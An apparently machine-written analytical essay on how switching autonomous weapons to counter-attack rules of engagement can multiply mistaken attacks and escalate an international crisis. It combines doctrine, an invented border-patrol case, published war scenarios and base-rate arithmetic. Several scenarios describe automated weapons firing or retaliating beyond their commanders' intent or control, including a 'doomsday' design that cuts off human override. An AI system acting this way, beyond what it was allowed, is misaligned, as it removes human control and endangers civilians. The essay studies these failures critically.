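# Escalation risk when autonomous weapons switch to a counter-attack posture in an international crisis

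## What a counter-attack posture is and how it changes what a machine will attack

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Sari (2026) notes that most definitions are based on this capacity, including the one in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships carry as a last defence against missiles, entered service in 1980. During an engagement it searches, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences.

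What an autonomous weapon attacks depends on its rules as much as on its sensors. Its posture is the set of rules in force that determines what it may fire on and who must approve. In a counter-attack posture, the weapon responds with force to an attack or signs of one, and needs less proof or less approval to do so. Commanders have most reason to order this posture in a crisis, a period of high tension and military activity between states before either has launched an armed attack. Because the weapon can act on signs alone, it may fire on something that was not attacking anybody, and the other state or its machines may retaliate.

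Writers on autonomous weapons usually grade human control by a person's place in the "loop" of detecting, deciding and firing. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) uses three grades from Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, a person chooses or approves each target. With a human on the loop, the machine selects targets and fires, but a supervisor can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises in real time. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, objected that this grading focuses on the computer and neglects how work is divided between computer and operator, which can change during a mission. The objection is useful for understanding posture switches because "in" or "on" the loop is often a setting, and the same gun can be switched from one to the other within hours.

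In an invented case, an uncrewed patrol vehicle guards a disputed land border. It carries a radar, a thermal camera, a loudspeaker and a machine gun, and a duty officer monitors it on a screen from a post some kilometres back. At 02:40 the radar detects a vehicle without lights, 900 metres away and approaching at 30 kilometres an hour. The patrol vehicle hails it twice and gets no answer. The software classes it as "wheeled, type unknown", which makes it an unknown contact, meaning something detected but not yet identified as friendly, neutral or hostile. It could be a smuggler's truck, a farmer's pickup with broken headlamps, a lorry from the patrol's own army with a failed radio, or a scout car from the other side.

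### The rules that govern firing

Rules of engagement are a military authority's orders on when, and within what limits, its forces may start or continue fighting. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, gives them several purposes, including controlling the transition from peacetime to war and keeping a country's own actions from forcing an opponent to respond in self-defence. The rules therefore help limit escalation.

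US commanders may respond in self-defence to a hostile act or hostile intent, even under the most restrained posture. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the forces, people or property that the rules protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against them. Under the US rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and whether a threat is imminent is judged on all the facts known at the time.

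The unlit vehicle has committed no hostile act, but whether it shows hostile intent is harder to say. On a quiet night, the duty officer would probably take it for a lost driver. After a week of shelling and a warning about car bombs, the same officer might take it for a car bomb, even though the radar track is identical. A person makes that adjustment without writing anything down, but for a machine, somebody has to write it beforehand as limits on speed, heading and place. The US Army's *ATP 3-01.8*, a 2016 manual on defence against air attack, calls limits of this sort hostile criteria.

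Commanders can also allow troops to fire on people for belonging to a particular force, whatever they are doing. Once the proper US authority declares a force hostile, troops may attack its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness. Such a declaration would still not tell the patrol whether it may fire, because the patrol does not know whose vehicle it has found.

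Air defenders handle the problem of identifying targets with three control orders, which the US Army calls weapons control statuses. The orders cover weapons that fire at aircraft, drones and missiles, but the same logic applies to a vehicle on a border road.

| Control order | What crews may fire on | The unlit vehicle at 02:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on orders from higher authority | The patrol tracks it and reports |
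| Weapons tight | Only targets identified as hostile | The patrol tracks it and reports, because silence does not identify it as hostile |
| Weapons free | Any target not positively identified as friendly | The patrol may fire |

A machine may attack an unidentified contact under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Electronic identification does little to solve this problem. Identification, friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded query and waits for the right reply, and SIPRI points out that in practice it can confirm only friends. It gets no reply from an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a dead transponder, so it cannot tell them apart.

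Read literally, weapons free would also allow an attack on a farmer's truck after the camera had recognised it as one, because a neutral vehicle is not a friendly one. The rest of the rules of engagement, and the law of armed conflict behind them, protect the farmer. A human gunner applies these without being told, but a programmer who copies only the one-line definition into software leaves them out.

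### Four steps from alarm to fire

A posture switch begins with a trigger, the order or preset condition that moves a system from one posture to another. In the simplest case, a brigade commander on the border hears of troop movements opposite and orders the duty officer to switch the patrol to the readier rules. The commander has weighed the situation, knows that the posture has changed and can change it back. The order may also be meant for the other side to see. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) suggests that openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation could signal determination, because humans would no longer decide whether to fire if the opponent crossed a programmed red line.

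A change in alert level can also trigger the switch. US air defenders use white when an attack is improbable, yellow when it is probable, and red when it is imminent or under way. US doctrine keeps these warnings separate from the control orders, which govern firing. A planner could still link the two, so that a change to red puts every patrol on the border at weapons free. An officer who raised the alert to red, perhaps only to get crews ready, would then also change the firing rules.

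Two rules in the US Army manual show how people could lose control of such an arrangement. A local commander may, with approval, raise the warning above the level set for the whole area, but may not lower it below that level. When a unit loses all communications, any rule changes already scheduled still take effect on time. Both rules make sense for crewed batteries that expect an attack. On the border, however, the patrol could move to weapons free at 02:00 as planned even if the two governments had settled the matter at 01:30, because nobody could reach the post to cancel the change.

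With a third kind of trigger, the machine changes posture based on its own assessment of events, without a person's involvement. The assessment may be narrow and physical. If the patrol's microphones register gunfire, or its radio link goes dead in what looks like jamming, the software loads rules that let it attack more readily. The assessment may also be broad, drawing on intelligence reports, troop movements and news that relations between the two states have worsened. A commander can test the narrow kind on a firing range, but nobody can rehearse the broad kind in the same way because it depends on a particular dispute between particular governments.

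The second step is the new rule set, which need not involve new software. Operators can adjust the range of target speeds at which Phalanx will fire. Kongsberg, the Norwegian maker of the Naval Strike Missile, reports that users can reprogram the missile's attack criteria, such as the zones where it may engage, to suit different rules of engagement. In the border example, the restrained set requires that a target be identified as hostile and that the officer approve each shot. The counter-attack set allows fire on any vehicle within 600 metres that is approaching, ignores two hails and has not identified itself as friendly, unless the officer intervenes.

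The third step is the treatment of unknown contacts, with the same sensor data under both sets. Under the restrained set, the vehicle remains unknown, so the patrol follows it with the camera, repeats the hail and sends the picture to the post. Under the counter-attack set, the software no longer has to establish what the vehicle is. It checks the range, the direction of travel, the two unanswered hails and the missing friendly signal, and these conditions are all soon met.

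Much depends on how the rules allow a contact to be identified. The US Army's counter-drone manual, *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), describes two methods. Positive identification relies on the contact's own characteristics, seen by eye or measured by sensor. Procedural identification relies on where the contact is, when, and on what heading. The Army prefers positive identification but expects units to combine the two. If a road has been closed to traffic since dusk, a procedural rule counts against anyone on it, whether a scout car or a farmer who never heard about the closure. The manual also warns that an unidentified drone may be the precursor to an attack, and tells units that may have been observed to prepare for artillery fire. A wrong guess about an unknown contact does much less harm if the unit takes cover than if it fires.

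The fourth step is the engagement. If the officer does nothing, the gun does not fire under the restrained rules but does under the counter-attack rules. At 30 kilometres an hour, the vehicle covers the 300 metres between detection and the firing line in 36 seconds. In that time the officer has to notice the alarm, look at a thermal image of a truck, remember which posture is in force and decide whether to stop the gun. If the link to the post fails during those seconds, a patrol under the restrained rules can no longer attack, while one under the counter-attack rules continues unsupervised. A late order to stop may not help. In US air defence, an order to cease engagement stops the firing sequence, but missiles already in flight continue to the target.

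A mistaken attack, meaning an attack on something that was not hostile or that commanders did not mean to hit, can happen without a fault. If the driver was a farmer, the attack was mistaken even though the sensors worked and the software followed its rules.

### Weapons whose automation is a setting

The patrol is invented, but the switch on its control panel has real counterparts. Phalanx has an automatic mode, in which the computer selects the threat and fires, and a manual mode, in which it recommends fire and an operator pulls the trigger. The automatic mode exists because, as Leys observes, the ship could be lost in the seconds spent waiting for a crew member's approval. The computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether it will hit the ship if it keeps to its path, and whether its speed is within the set band. It does not check nationality or purpose, and IFF equipment is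 uncommon on guns of this class. That is tolerable against a missile a few seconds from impact, because very little else behaves like one, but far more things behave like an unlit vehicle on a border road.

Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for larger warships, is used for both attack and defence, but its fully automatic mode is only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Patriot, the US Army's long-range air-defence missile, is set either to require approval before firing or to fire automatically, depending on the nature and imminence of the threat. In automatic mode, Patriot crews can also give an "engage hold" order, which stops the system from attacking one specified target. Aegis and Patriot crews have nonetheless shot down civilian and friendly aircraft.

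People set these modes by hand. A US military specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, provides for operators to manually enter "doctrine", the instructions that adjust and select automated reactions, into a ship's combat system. According to SIPRI, a commander decides to activate an air-defence system, supervises it and can stop it, but the institute found too little public information on engagement rules to compare systems in detail.

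The real system most like the border patrol is a South Korean gun turret, the Super aEgis II, which can lock on to a person three kilometres away in daylight. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to carry out every step of an attack by itself, including a spoken warning. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company revised it to offer three modes. In the first, an operator must type a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. In the second, the operator only supervises, and in the third the gun works alone. DODAAM reported that, as of 2017, all its customers had chosen the first mode. If accurate, that is mildly reassuring about peacetime practice, but customers might choose differently in a crisis, and the other two modes are already installed.

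*Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding US Air Force advisory on protecting airfields from small drones and other short-range threats, describes firing authority that changes with the threat. The area air defence commander may delegate authority over warnings, control orders and individual engagements to local commanders, with conditions and limits that depend on the threat level and the complexity of the engagements. At bases inside the United States, commanders follow the standing rules for the use of force or federal law unless an activated war plan or an order from national leaders changes this. Such an order is a trigger in the full sense, and a person gives it. The advisory sets out who may loosen the rules, but it does not record a crisis in which anyone did so for a particular weapon.

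Neither SIPRI's survey nor these US manuals show a deployed system that changes posture on its own assessment of politics, though commanders have been able to switch some naval weapons to a readier setting for decades. The closest example SIPRI described is a system that becomes more cautious on its own. Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets aimed at armoured vehicles, reportedly shuts itself off if it is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle and loses contact with the remote operator. A weapon that changes posture on its own political assessment could still exist, since the survey dates from 2017 and militaries keep much of the detail secret.

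### What the shot means between two states

Crisis stability is the degree to which adversaries in a confrontation lack reasons to strike first. It is low when each government suspects that the side that fires second will lose. A posture switch can affect crisis stability before anyone fires, because a patrol that has gone to weapons free may look to the other side like a precaution or like the first move of an attack.

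In work that The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, draws on, Richard Smoke used "escalation" to mean one side crossing a limit that both had recognised. The size of the act matters less than the limit it crosses, so a short burst of machine-gun fire across a border can be more escalatory than a large exercise well behind it.

Strategists sort escalation into three kinds by intent. It is deliberate when a government means to raise the stakes, as when it orders the patrol to destroy the next vehicle that approaches so that the neighbour will back down. Sacks defines escalation as inadvertent when it follows from an act that was intended but whose escalatory effect was not, and as accidental when it begins with an act nobody intended. Escalation is inadvertent if the brigade commander loosens the rules to protect the post and the neighbour takes this for preparation to attack and moves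 up its artillery. It is accidental if it begins with the killing of the farmer.

In the border case, the last two overlap. The commander did not mean to kill a farmer, but deliberately changed the posture, which made the death possible. Calling it all an accident would hide the commander's decision. It may also fail to convince the neighbour because, as The Forge argues, errors are more likely to look deliberate when tension is high.

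Suppose, finally, that the neighbour has its own patrol across the border, with similar rules. Its sensors register gunfire from the other side, which meets its conditions for a hostile act, and it shoots back. This is automated retaliation, in which a machine responds with force when preset conditions are met. Both governments might prefer an off-ramp, a way to step back from the confrontation with tolerable political damage. But by the time a minister hears about the farmer's truck, there may already be casualties on both sides.

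## Constructed scenarios of a crisis that machines make worse

Analysts first studied the problem through stories much like that of the border patrol, because they had little else to study. In 2018, Leys had no historical data on how autonomous weapons affect a crisis, so he constructed five scenarios. Each draws on a real confrontation and uses machines similar to ones that armed forces had already deployed or prototyped. In three of them, a machine uses force, or is ready to use it, without a person's approval.

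### Three confrontations with China and North Korea

In one scenario, China announces that it will enforce an air defence identification zone, an area where a state requires aircraft to identify themselves, over contested islands in the South China Sea. The United States rejects the zone and flies patrols through it. Four autonomous combat drones are escorting a crewed F-35 fighter there when a Chinese drone begins to harass the group. The Chinese drone comes so close that one escort's software registers an imminent danger to the F-35. The escort is too near the F-35 to shoot, so it rams the Chinese drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed patrols.

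The Chinese drone's approach triggers the escort's rule to protect the crewed aircraft, by collision if necessary. Leys leaves open whether the ramming was a mistake. A drone sent only to annoy can fly the same path as one sent to collide, and the escort's software has no way to tell them apart. The F-35 pilot is the only person there and would have a moment at most to intervene. A better opportunity came before take-off, when somebody set the distance at which the escort would treat an approaching drone as a threat.

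Leys expects such a clash to be less dangerous than one that kills a pilot, and compares two seizures from 2016. Iran's detention of ten US sailors in January caused a public outcry, while China's capture of a US Navy underwater drone in December caused little reaction. But leaders may also order patrols that they would have avoided if pilots were at risk. Leys suggests that autonomous weapons could make crises over disputed territory more likely but less dangerous. Two seizures by different countries are weak evidence for that. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats it as an open question whether fighting without human casualties would lower the threshold for conflict.

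In the Korean scenario, a congressional report urges the Pentagon to save money and lives by replacing US soldiers along the Demilitarized Zone, the buffer strip between the two Koreas, with robotic sentries. The soldiers are too few to stop an invasion, but their deaths would make it politically difficult for a US president to stay out of the war, whereas the loss of some robots would not. To restore South Korea's confidence, Washington could adopt what Leys calls a "doomsday device": weapons placed in the area and programmed to strike North Korean targets under a set condition, such as a large enough body of troops crossing the zone. The weapons would cut all communication with US commanders when the software triggered a strike, so that nobody in Washington could lose their nerve and call it off.

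The weapons attack without further permission once a preset condition is met. Leys mentions that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could be mistaken for an invasion. An exercise could set off the weapons only if somebody had written the condition loosely, since troops training on their own side have not crossed any boundary. A planner who wanted earlier warning might well choose "troops massing near the zone", and an exercise could then meet the condition even with every sensor reading correctly. US commanders can intervene until the condition is met but not afterwards, because the design deliberately shuts them out.

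The remaining scenario starts during tension in the South China Sea. An autonomous US combat aircraft classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and attacks first. The clash destroys both machines, along with the records that might have explained it, and war follows. The United States orders a handful of stealthy autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese naval vessel they meet. Each side then destroys much of the other's satellite and command network in the Pacific. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire, but nobody can reach the submersibles, and one of them sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. US officials have to admit that they cannot recall the submersibles until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

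This scenario contains two separate failures. The aircraft's rule allowed it to fire pre-emptively in response to a radar signal. Nobody can find out whether the software misread that signal, and only a requirement for human approval of the first shot could have prevented the attack. The submersible received a clear order to sink Chinese warships and sank one. Its attack was a mistake because its commanders no longer wanted it. They could have prevented it when they gave the order by setting the order to expire after, say, ten days. Without such a limit, the United States could not give the credible assurance that a ceasefire needs. Such a weapon is plausible. Leys cites CAPTOR, a US system that waits underwater until it identifies the sonar signature of an enemy ship.

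### Alarms with no attack behind them

Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, imagined a mistake in national missile defence. Their fictional US system, Global Eye, scans sensor data and can launch interceptors by itself when its software detects a missile launch with high certainty. Unusual atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait produce a glare on the horizon, which the software mistakes for a series of missile launches, and the system fires its interceptors. Chinese radar picks them up, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

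This can happen even when every sensor works, because the software misinterprets real light. Arnold and Toner call this a failure of robustness, in which abnormal or unexpected input makes a system malfunction. They also describe failures of specification, where a system pursues something subtly different from what its designer intended, and failures of assurance, where people cannot adequately monitor or control a system in operation.

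In Arnold and Toner's scenario, the Chinese radar works properly, but people draw the wrong conclusion from what it shows. US operators cannot intervene because the system is meant to eliminate the delay they would cause. The Chinese commanders could hold back, but they order the strike. A Soviet false alarm in 1983 partly inspired the scenario. The officer on duty that day judged the warning to be false, whereas nobody in the scenario catches the error.

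Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe two swarms of autonomous weapons facing each other at close range in a severe crisis. Each side's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, either by evading or by shooting before the other swarm can destroy its own. A sudden movement, a malfunction, or sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could start the fighting. People had time to check false alarms in the Cold War because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, but they would have no such time with swarms this close together.

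A false alarm is more dangerous if both sides have automated their retaliation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this with the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading fed a sudden collapse in prices. In a fuller version of the scenario, military leaders fear a surprise attack too fast for people to answer. They would prefer that every country automated less, but they do not trust their rivals to hold back, so they gradually hand retaliation over to machines. Then one system malfunctions, detects an attack that is not happening and retaliates at once, and the other side's machines detect this real attack and respond as programmed.

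In this story, one malfunction is enough to cause a war, because every later strike responds to a real attack. More reliable machines on the second side would not have helped, and might have made its response more certain. The useful time to intervene was years earlier, when officials gave up the power to approve retaliation.

It is uncertain whether states would hand such decisions to machines, especially decisions about nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges recent assurances from several nations but questions whether every nuclear power would keep to them, since automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It also concedes that delegating decisions to AI could make those decisions more rational. The retaliation scenario leaves out that possibility because it assumes the machine is wrong.

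### Escalation without a malfunction

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a war that starts without a false alarm in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* ("omnicidal" means killing all or almost all humans). In their scenario, states trade less and so have less to lose from war. Millions of drones guard disputed borders, controlled by AI systems because people cannot coordinate so many at once. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening their defence policies and coding the new "red lines" into the drones. When one side crosses a line, the other's fleet attacks. That attack crosses a deeper line, which sets off a larger response, and so on. Leaders who want to stop find it hard in practice and also look weak to their own public.

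The machines are programmed to counter-attack when a line is crossed, and every one of them may identify its target correctly. In Arnold and Toner's terms, this is closest to a failure of specification, because the leaders wanted a threat that would never have to be carried out but programmed the machines to carry it out.

Pricing software has already behaved in this way. Altmann and Sauer recall that in 2011 two sellers' pricing algorithms on Amazon drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Suppose one program always asks 2 per cent less than its rival and the other always asks 25 per cent more. Each full round then multiplies the price by 0.98 × 1.25, or 1.225, so the price doubles in fewer than four rounds. An owner who tested either program alone would find no error.

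The price climbs only if the multiplier is above one, and the red-line scenario similarly requires each response to be large enough to provoke a larger one. If the responses shrink, or if the next line is too far away to cross, the exchange dies out. Critch and Tsimerman meet this condition by making the early counter-attacks "overly zealous". That is conceivable, since a leader trying to look tough has a reason to program a large response, but they offer no evidence for it. They cover the last step, from many automated conflicts to a war that kills nearly everyone, in one sentence, and it is much harder to accept than the border clashes.

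Financial markets have automatic "circuit breakers", which suspended trading in the 2010 crash. They could do so because one authority set the rules for all the traders. Altmann and Sauer point out that no such authority stands above two hostile governments.

A weapon's software might adopt a strategy that includes pre-emptive strikes its commanders never foresaw, a case Leys raises that is hard to class as either a malfunction or correct operation. Leys compares this to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go player in 2017 and played against itself in ways experts found alien. Leys thinks militaries could only partly reduce such surprises, because a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy. Human soldiers also sometimes fire without permission, but a commander can better predict how they will interpret their rules.

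Keeping people in charge of every decision may not prevent escalation either. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, imagines a "flash war" over Taiwan in 2030 in which neither side uses fully autonomous weapons. At 06:30 a Taiwanese coastguard boat collides with a Chinese uncrewed vessel and sinks it. Within an hour, a US decision-support system has recommended a show of force, and the White House has sent a bomber over the Taiwan Strait. A similar Chinese system warns of a possible US strike and recommends attacking first with conventional weapons. China's leaders agree at 07:50, and five minutes later the US system recommends a limited nuclear response. Leaders on both sides approve every step, and millions of people die.

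The software in Johnson's story only gives advice, so this is not an example of an autonomous weapon switching posture. The story still shows a weakness in human approval as a safeguard, because leaders with five minutes to decide may have little to go on except the machine's assessment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general problem as a combination of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond, in which no AI has to decide on war by itself.

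### Where a person could have stepped in

The scenarios differ in whether something has to malfunction and in who has the last real chance to prevent the escalation.

| Scenario | Is a malfunction needed? | Last real chance to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Escort rams a Chinese drone | No | The F-35 pilot, for a moment |
| Preset strike in Korea | Not if an exercise can meet the condition | US commanders, before the condition occurs |
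| US aircraft attacks a radar | Unknown, because the records are lost | Whoever allowed it to fire first |
| Submersible breaks a ceasefire | No | The commander who gave an order with no end date |
| Glare taken for missile launches | Yes, in the software | Chinese commanders |
| Automatic retaliation on both sides | Yes, but only once | Officials who gave up the power to approve retaliation |
| Hard-coded red lines | No | Leaders willing to look weak |
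| Flash war over Taiwan | No | Leaders on both sides, at every step |

Wider testing might have exposed Global Eye's trouble with glare, but it would not have saved the cruiser, because the submersible would have passed any test of whether it could find and sink a Chinese warship. When a weapon escalates a crisis by working correctly, the orders themselves need to change, for example by adding time limits, smaller responses or a way to cancel them.

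Where the mistake happens also matters. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) distinguishes tactical decisions by automated systems on the battlefield from strategic errors made elsewhere, such as a false warning of imminent attack. After the ramming, two governments have lost a drone or two and can still talk, whereas after the glare, Chinese commanders think their country is under attack and may have only minutes to decide. A rule that is tolerable for an escort drone could therefore be reckless for a national missile defence.

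### Coherence and likelihood

A scenario can show that each step on a path to war could follow from the one before. That is enough to refute some general claims. For example, anyone who believes that reliable machines cannot cause an unwanted escalation has to explain what is wrong with the submersible scenario.

A constructed scenario cannot show how likely its path to escalation is. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an even chance of happening once the previous one has. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Adding detail can never make a scenario more probable, though it often makes it more convincing. But the danger should not be dismissed because each scenario is improbable. With twenty independent sequences of this kind, the chance that at least one would occur is about 47 per cent. Arnold and Toner similarly say that their exact scenarios may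 never happen but that people should expect many like them. Nobody has measured the numbers needed for a real calculation.

Most of the writers are careful not to overstate what their scenarios show. Leys calls the scenarios illustrative rather than predictive, and Critch and Tsimerman present theirs as possibilities that people can avoid. Johnson also says that fictional scenarios can illustrate but not predict, and admits that their hypotheses cannot be falsified. Yet Johnson concludes that the Taiwan stories support one theory of nuclear risk over another, the theory that low-level aggression between nuclear powers carries an unavoidable danger of nuclear war. The stories cannot support it, because Johnson wrote the nuclear exchange into them. The Forge makes a related criticism of a report in which CNA, a US research organisation, judged automated systems likely to cause escalation but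 gave no empirical cases.

A writer can also make the same uncertainty lead to opposite results. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish military jet and Russia suggests that its targeting system malfunctioned. Nobody can check this, but the United States, which does not want to fight, can use the claim to avoid escalating. In the South China Sea scenario, doubt about why a machine fired leads to war instead. Leys is right that both are possible. Which is more common depends on how leaders respond to such claims, and scenarios contain no evidence about that.

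Later events can still make a scenario's assumptions more or less believable. In 2018 it was reasonable to doubt that the machines would exist. Vision of Humanity's account of the 2026 Global Peace Index now reports that Russia has fielded drones that identify targets without a human operator. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that the appearance of such weapons in combat, even in limited form, leaves far less room for human judgment in a crisis. Their use in an existing war shows that the hardware works, but it is weak evidence of whether governments would risk using it in a confrontation they hoped to keep peaceful.

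The Belfer Center judges that US policymakers would probably not use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and the difficulty of understanding how advanced AI models work. It expects them to limit autonomous systems to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines. However, it also expects better defences against drones to make developing fully autonomous weapons more urgent, so policymakers may face growing pressure to relax those limits.

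## Calculating how a lower firing threshold multiplies mistaken attacks

Arithmetic can partly answer a question that scenarios leave open, which is how many more mistakes a readier posture would cause. A setting that lets a weapon catch more real threats usually also makes it fire at more harmless contacts. All the numbers for the border patrol here are illustrative, so the results show how these quantities affect one another but cannot predict how often a real patrol would fire.

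### The cost of firing and the cost of waiting

Suppose the patrol's software estimates a probability, p, that the unlit vehicle is hostile. Call the cost of a mistaken attack C1 and the cost of a missed threat C2. Firing does harm if the vehicle is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Waiting does harm if the vehicle is hostile, so its expected cost is p × C2. Firing is the cheaper choice when

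p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Programmers know this rule from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which deals with decisions where one kind of error is worse than another. The documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, applies it to bank loans.

If C1 is 100 and C2 is 10, the patrol should fire only when p exceeds 100/110, or about 0.91. If C2 rises to 100, the threshold falls to 0.50. The patrol would then fire on a vehicle that the software rates as 60 per cent likely to be hostile, which it would not do at the 0.91 threshold.

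The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and a crisis can raise both. If killing a farmer could now start a war, C1 might rise from 100 to 1,000, which would bring the threshold back to 0.91. The officer at the post may give the risk of war less weight, because a missed car bomb would kill the officer's own soldiers, while a war would harm the whole country. A threshold that seems prudent to the officer may therefore be far too low for the government.

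C2 also depends on what the weapon protects. Failing to fire on an incoming missile could kill a warship's crew, but failing to fire on a scout car might lose the army one uncrewed vehicle. The rule also covers only firing and waiting. If the patrol can back away or warn the post to take cover, a missed threat does less damage and the threshold should rise.

### Rare threats and frequent false alarms

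The estimate of p depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all contacts that are hostile. Suppose that 1,000 unknown vehicles approach the border over several months and one of them is hostile. Under the restrained rules, the patrol attacks 60 per cent of hostile vehicles and 0.01 per cent of harmless ones. Under the counter-attack rules, it attacks 95 per cent of hostile vehicles and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Because 999 of the vehicles are harmless, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent leads to about ten mistaken attacks on average.

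| Rules (illustrative figures) | Hostile vehicles per 1,000 | Hostile vehicles attacked | Mistaken attacks | Mistaken share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 14% |
| Counter-attack | 1 | 0.95 | 10 | 91% |
| Restrained | 100 | 60 | 0.09 | 0.15% |
| Counter-attack | 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% |

When one vehicle in 1,000 is hostile, the switch produces about 28 extra mistaken attacks for each extra threat it stops. When 100 in 1,000 are hostile, it stops 35 more threats and causes about nine more mistaken attacks. If a mistaken attack is as harmful as a missed threat, the switch is justified once about 28 vehicles in every 1,000 are hostile. If a mistaken attack is ten times as harmful, that number rises to about 220.

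A commander can therefore defend the switch only if the crisis has actually made hostile contacts more common, or if missing a threat would do as much harm as 28 mistaken attacks. The second condition may hold for a missile heading for a warship, but hardly for a truck heading for an uncrewed vehicle.

Rising tension is weak evidence that more vehicles on this road are hostile, and the patrol's own alarms could mislead the commander about how many are. If one vehicle in every 1,000 is hostile, the patrol attacks about 0.7 vehicles per 1,000 under the restrained rules and about 11 under the counter-attack rules. An officer who counted attacks without checking what the patrol had hit would see a sixteenfold rise in apparent threats, although only the setting had changed.

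A crisis can also put more harmless traffic on the road, such as families leaving the area or lorries carrying reservists. If harmless contacts double, so do mistaken attacks. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that Patriot batteries had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so even a very small error rate could lead to deaths.

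Tests can hide the problem if they contain too many threats. Suppose the manufacturer tries the counter-attack rules on 500 hostile and 500 harmless vehicles. The patrol attacks 475 hostile vehicles and five harmless ones, so the manufacturer can accurately report that 99 per cent of the patrol's attacks were correct. On the real road, with one hostile vehicle in 1,000, about 9 per cent of the same patrol's attacks would be correct. That is far below even the relaxed threshold of 0.50, so software that fires on these alarms must be overestimating p. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the cost rule is safe to use if the model's probabilities match real frequencies and the data are representative and plentiful.

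### One flaw in many weapons

The calculation so far counts each mistake as a separate event. Scharre is more concerned with how much harm a faulty weapon can do before a person stops it. This "damage potential" depends on the weapon's warhead, speed of attack, ammunition and range, and on the delay before people can intervene.

Scharre compares weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor. HARM, a US missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. Harpy, an Israeli drone that crashes into radars, can search for more than two and a half hours, but each one can destroy only one target. A hypothetical reusable drone that could fire without human approval could repeat the same mistake until it ran out of missiles. If a person had to approve each shot, the first mistake might still happen, but the operator could refuse the next shot.

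The reusable drone also raises a problem specific to crises. Operators cannot recover a Harpy, so launching one is already a decision to use force. But they can send a reusable drone on patrol before any fighting starts, which Scharre argues could leave the decision to begin hostilities to the machine.

Supervision helps only if the supervisor notices the fault and understands it. Scharre recounts that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. The border officer has a simpler machine to watch but less time. If the patrol attacks one vehicle every two minutes during an evacuation, and the officer needs ten minutes to recognise the pattern, the patrol may have killed five families by then.

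Shared software can spread one fault across a whole fleet. Suppose 50 posts each meet the same unusual type of farm truck on the same night. If 50 human gunners each have a separate 1 per cent chance of firing on it by mistake, they will almost never make more than four mistaken attacks in total. If 50 machines share software that has a 1 per cent chance of misreading that truck, there is a 99 per cent chance that none fires and a 1 per cent chance that all do. The average is half a mistaken attack in both cases, but 50 simultaneous attacks along a border would look like an offensive.

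Real gunners are less independent than this, since they share training, orders and rumours. Engineers who find the flaw in shared software can correct every machine with one update, but during a crisis they may find it only after the machines have fired. Scharre describes how eight F-22 fighters suffered a complete computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. Testing had not revealed the problem, even though the line's location was well known.

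### Why tests may miss a crisis

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that the performance of weapons using machine learning can deteriorate quickly outside the conditions of their training. A model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Varied training data do not fully solve this, because repeatedly adjusting a system to do well in one test area can make it worse elsewhere. Operators may not notice the errors, since they often cannot see how the model reached its answer.

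A crisis changes people's behaviour as well as their surroundings. Drivers turn off their lights to avoid being seen, soldiers move in civilian lorries, and nervous sentries fire into the air. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a border weapon that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. Engineers have few real crises to learn from, and the next may differ from all of them.

Low error rates are also hard to establish by testing. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To support the restrained patrol's illustrative rate of 0.01 per cent, they would need to test the system on about 30,000 harmless vehicles without a false alarm. Even then, the result would apply only to traffic like that in the test.

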